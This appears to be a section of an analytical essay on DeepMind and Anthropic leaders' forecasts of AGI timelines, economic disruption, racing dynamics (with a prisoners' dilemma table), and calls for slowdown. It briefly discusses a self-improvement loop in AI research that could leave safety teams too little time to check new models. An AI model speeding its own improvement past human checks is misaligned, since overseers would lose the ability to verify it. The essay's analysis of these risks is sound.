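Legg has come closest to saying how fast AI would improve. He expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, which would be neither a fast nor a slow takeoff in the usual sense. A laboratory could run thousands of copies of a minimal AGI as research assistants, but he presumably does not think that even they would quickly find whatever is missing. That fits with Hassabis's distinction between small improvements and leaps. Legg's estimate only covers the time until AI can match the best human achievements, and he does not seem to have said how long superintelligence would take after that.

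### How fast society would change

Hassabis's comparison with the Industrial Revolution has become firmer over time. In an August 2025 Guardian interview, he said the change would be ten times bigger and "maybe 10 times faster", as Crouse (2025) reported in *AI Will Be ’10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution,’*. By April 2026 he had dropped the "maybe", telling the 20VC podcast that AGI would be ten times the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed, unfolding over a decade instead of a century, according to The Decoder. At Stanford in May, he multiplied the two numbers to get a hundred times the Industrial Revolution and said even this was probably an underestimate.

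The multiplication makes sense for the rate of change, since ten times as much change in a tenth of the time is a hundred times as much per year. But he has not said what he is measuring. Suppose, for simplicity, that the Industrial Revolution doubled output per person in a century, which is growth of 0.7% a year. If ten times the impact means ten times that increase, output per person would be eleven times as large after a decade, which is growth of 27% a year. If it means ten doublings, output per person would double every year and be about a thousand times as large after a decade. Even the lower growth rate is above the 20% a year that Nordhaus thought was at least a century away.

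Hassabis said at Stanford that the economists he talks to are sceptical and ask where AI shows up in the figures for economic output. He thinks they should already be planning for a world without scarcity. But their question is fair, because rapid growth would eventually have to appear in those figures, and he has not offered a calculation of his own. The comparison conveys how large he thinks the change will be, but it is hard to test as a forecast.

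It is also weak evidence about self-improvement. A single AGI system that never improved could cause a decade of upheaval if companies could copy it cheaply and use it everywhere. And even if AI software improved very quickly, it might still take more than a decade to change medicine. Isomorphic Labs hopes to cut drug discovery from years to months, but a new drug would still need trials in patients.

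At Davos, Amodei distinguished AI's capabilities from their effects. He thought AI might be better than people at everything in one or two years, perhaps a little longer, but gave one to five years for the loss of half of all entry-level office jobs. He explained that the labour market adapts and that replacing workers takes time, but he worried that AI would eventually improve too fast for the market to keep adapting.

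Hassabis expected AI's effects over the next five years to be more like those of other new technologies. Some jobs would go and better ones would appear, though he thought hiring for junior jobs and internships might already be slowing. The world would be in "uncharted territory" only after AGI. This was consistent with his January forecast that AGI was five to ten years away. His October forecast of two to three years puts AGI within that five-year period, so either the period of ordinary change will be shorter than he said or the upheaval will start some time after AGI arrives.

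On 20VC he said that AI was somewhat overhyped for the next year but still underappreciated over about ten years. Little change in the economy in 2027 would therefore not show that he was wrong.

### Wanting a slower pace

Hassabis has said repeatedly that he would like AI to develop more slowly. At Davos he said that a pace slightly slower than even his own forecast might be good, so that society could get the transition right. He added that this would take coordination. Amodei said he preferred Hassabis's timeline to his own. He argued that he could not just slow down to match it, because rival countries were building the same technology and an agreement with them would be hard to enforce. He wanted the United States to stop selling advanced chips to China. He said the race would then be mainly between companies like his and Hassabis's, and he was confident the two of them could work something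 out.

At Stanford, Hassabis said that with a magic wand he would have built AGI in a research facility like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, where the best scientists could criticise one another's ideas and study each step. AGI might have come ten years later, but people would have had some of its benefits before then, because researchers could have built specialised systems like AlphaFold along the way. Chatbots made that plan unrealistic by giving companies a product they could improve with engineering and money.

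He described the result as a prisoners' dilemma, where each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Suppose labs A and B can each wait for more safety tests or release a model now. In each cell, the first number is lab A's gain and the second is lab B's.

| | B waits | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
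| **A releases now** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B waits, A gets 4 by releasing and only 3 by waiting. If B releases, A gets 1 by releasing and nothing by waiting. So A releases, B reasons the same way, and each ends up with 1 instead of 3. With a penalty of 2 for releasing early, A would get 2 by releasing if B waits and −1 if B releases, so waiting would be better in both cases. This is why goodwill between the leaders of the labs may not be enough, even if they all sincerely want to slow down.

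Hassabis accepts that governments have to be involved. He told Axios in May that safety work needed to speed up, and welcomed signs that the American government might require tests before companies release new models. But he worries that rules will be out of date by the time they take effect, and at Stanford he asked for regulation that could adapt quickly. In October he said that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation". Kanchwala thinks this fits poorly with a warning Hassabis reportedly gave in Dublin around the same time, that a serious security incident would happen within about two years unless governments and companies raised safety standards. The statements can both be true, but a government that waits until it is sure of the right rules may well have none in place when such an incident happens.

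The DeepMind Institute, which Legg launched in September 2026, has been more specific about pace. Its first proposals include independent tests of the most capable models and, if necessary, a coordinated slowdown in their development, according to 24matins' *Google DeepMind lance un institut dédié aux enjeux de l’AGI* (2026). The institute also calls for outside monitoring and more disclosure by companies. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, describes its subject as what comes after AGI, from safety to giving everyone a stake in the growth that AI brings.

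A slowdown that depends on test results would be easier to defend than a general wish for more time, because the labs could agree on the conditions beforehand. It would also suit a self-improvement loop that might close suddenly. But the institute is only a forum, so its proposals do not commit Google. The laboratory is still working on self-improvement, and at Davos Hassabis counted it among those trying to close the loop, although in 2025 he was not sure that a self-improving program was desirable. The prisoners' dilemma explains why he might pursue one despite his doubts.

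### Hassabis and the paper's feedback loop

Hassabis's view on whether the self-improvement loop can close is similar to the 2025 paper's. Shah and colleagues call it plausible, while Hassabis says it is possible but that the answer is unknown. Most of his doubts concern chemistry, physics and robotics, but the paper's assumption only requires the loop to work in AI research. He accepts that it can work in programming, which is where the concern in the paper starts.

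Shah and colleagues worry that a safety team would have too little time between one model and the next, while Hassabis talks more about whether governments, economists and the public will be ready. A ten-year transformation would be extremely fast for a parliament but would leave plenty of time for a safety team that now expects a new model every few months. Hassabis's comparison with the Industrial Revolution therefore does not describe the emergency addressed in Shah and colleagues' paper, in which AI research accelerates within months.

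At Davos he also said that if self-improvement did not "deliver the goods" by itself, the field would need other ideas to work, such as world models and continual learning. So he sees self-improvement as a possible alternative to the missing breakthroughs he otherwise expects people to make.

This could make his short forecast easier to defend. If automated research tripled the rate of big ideas from one every three years to one a year, the chance of at least two within three years would rise from 26% to 80%. But AI systems would have to make the kind of leap that he said in 2025 none had clearly shown. If they did, AGI would arrive through the acceleration that Shah and colleagues fear, which would leave people less time to check each new system.
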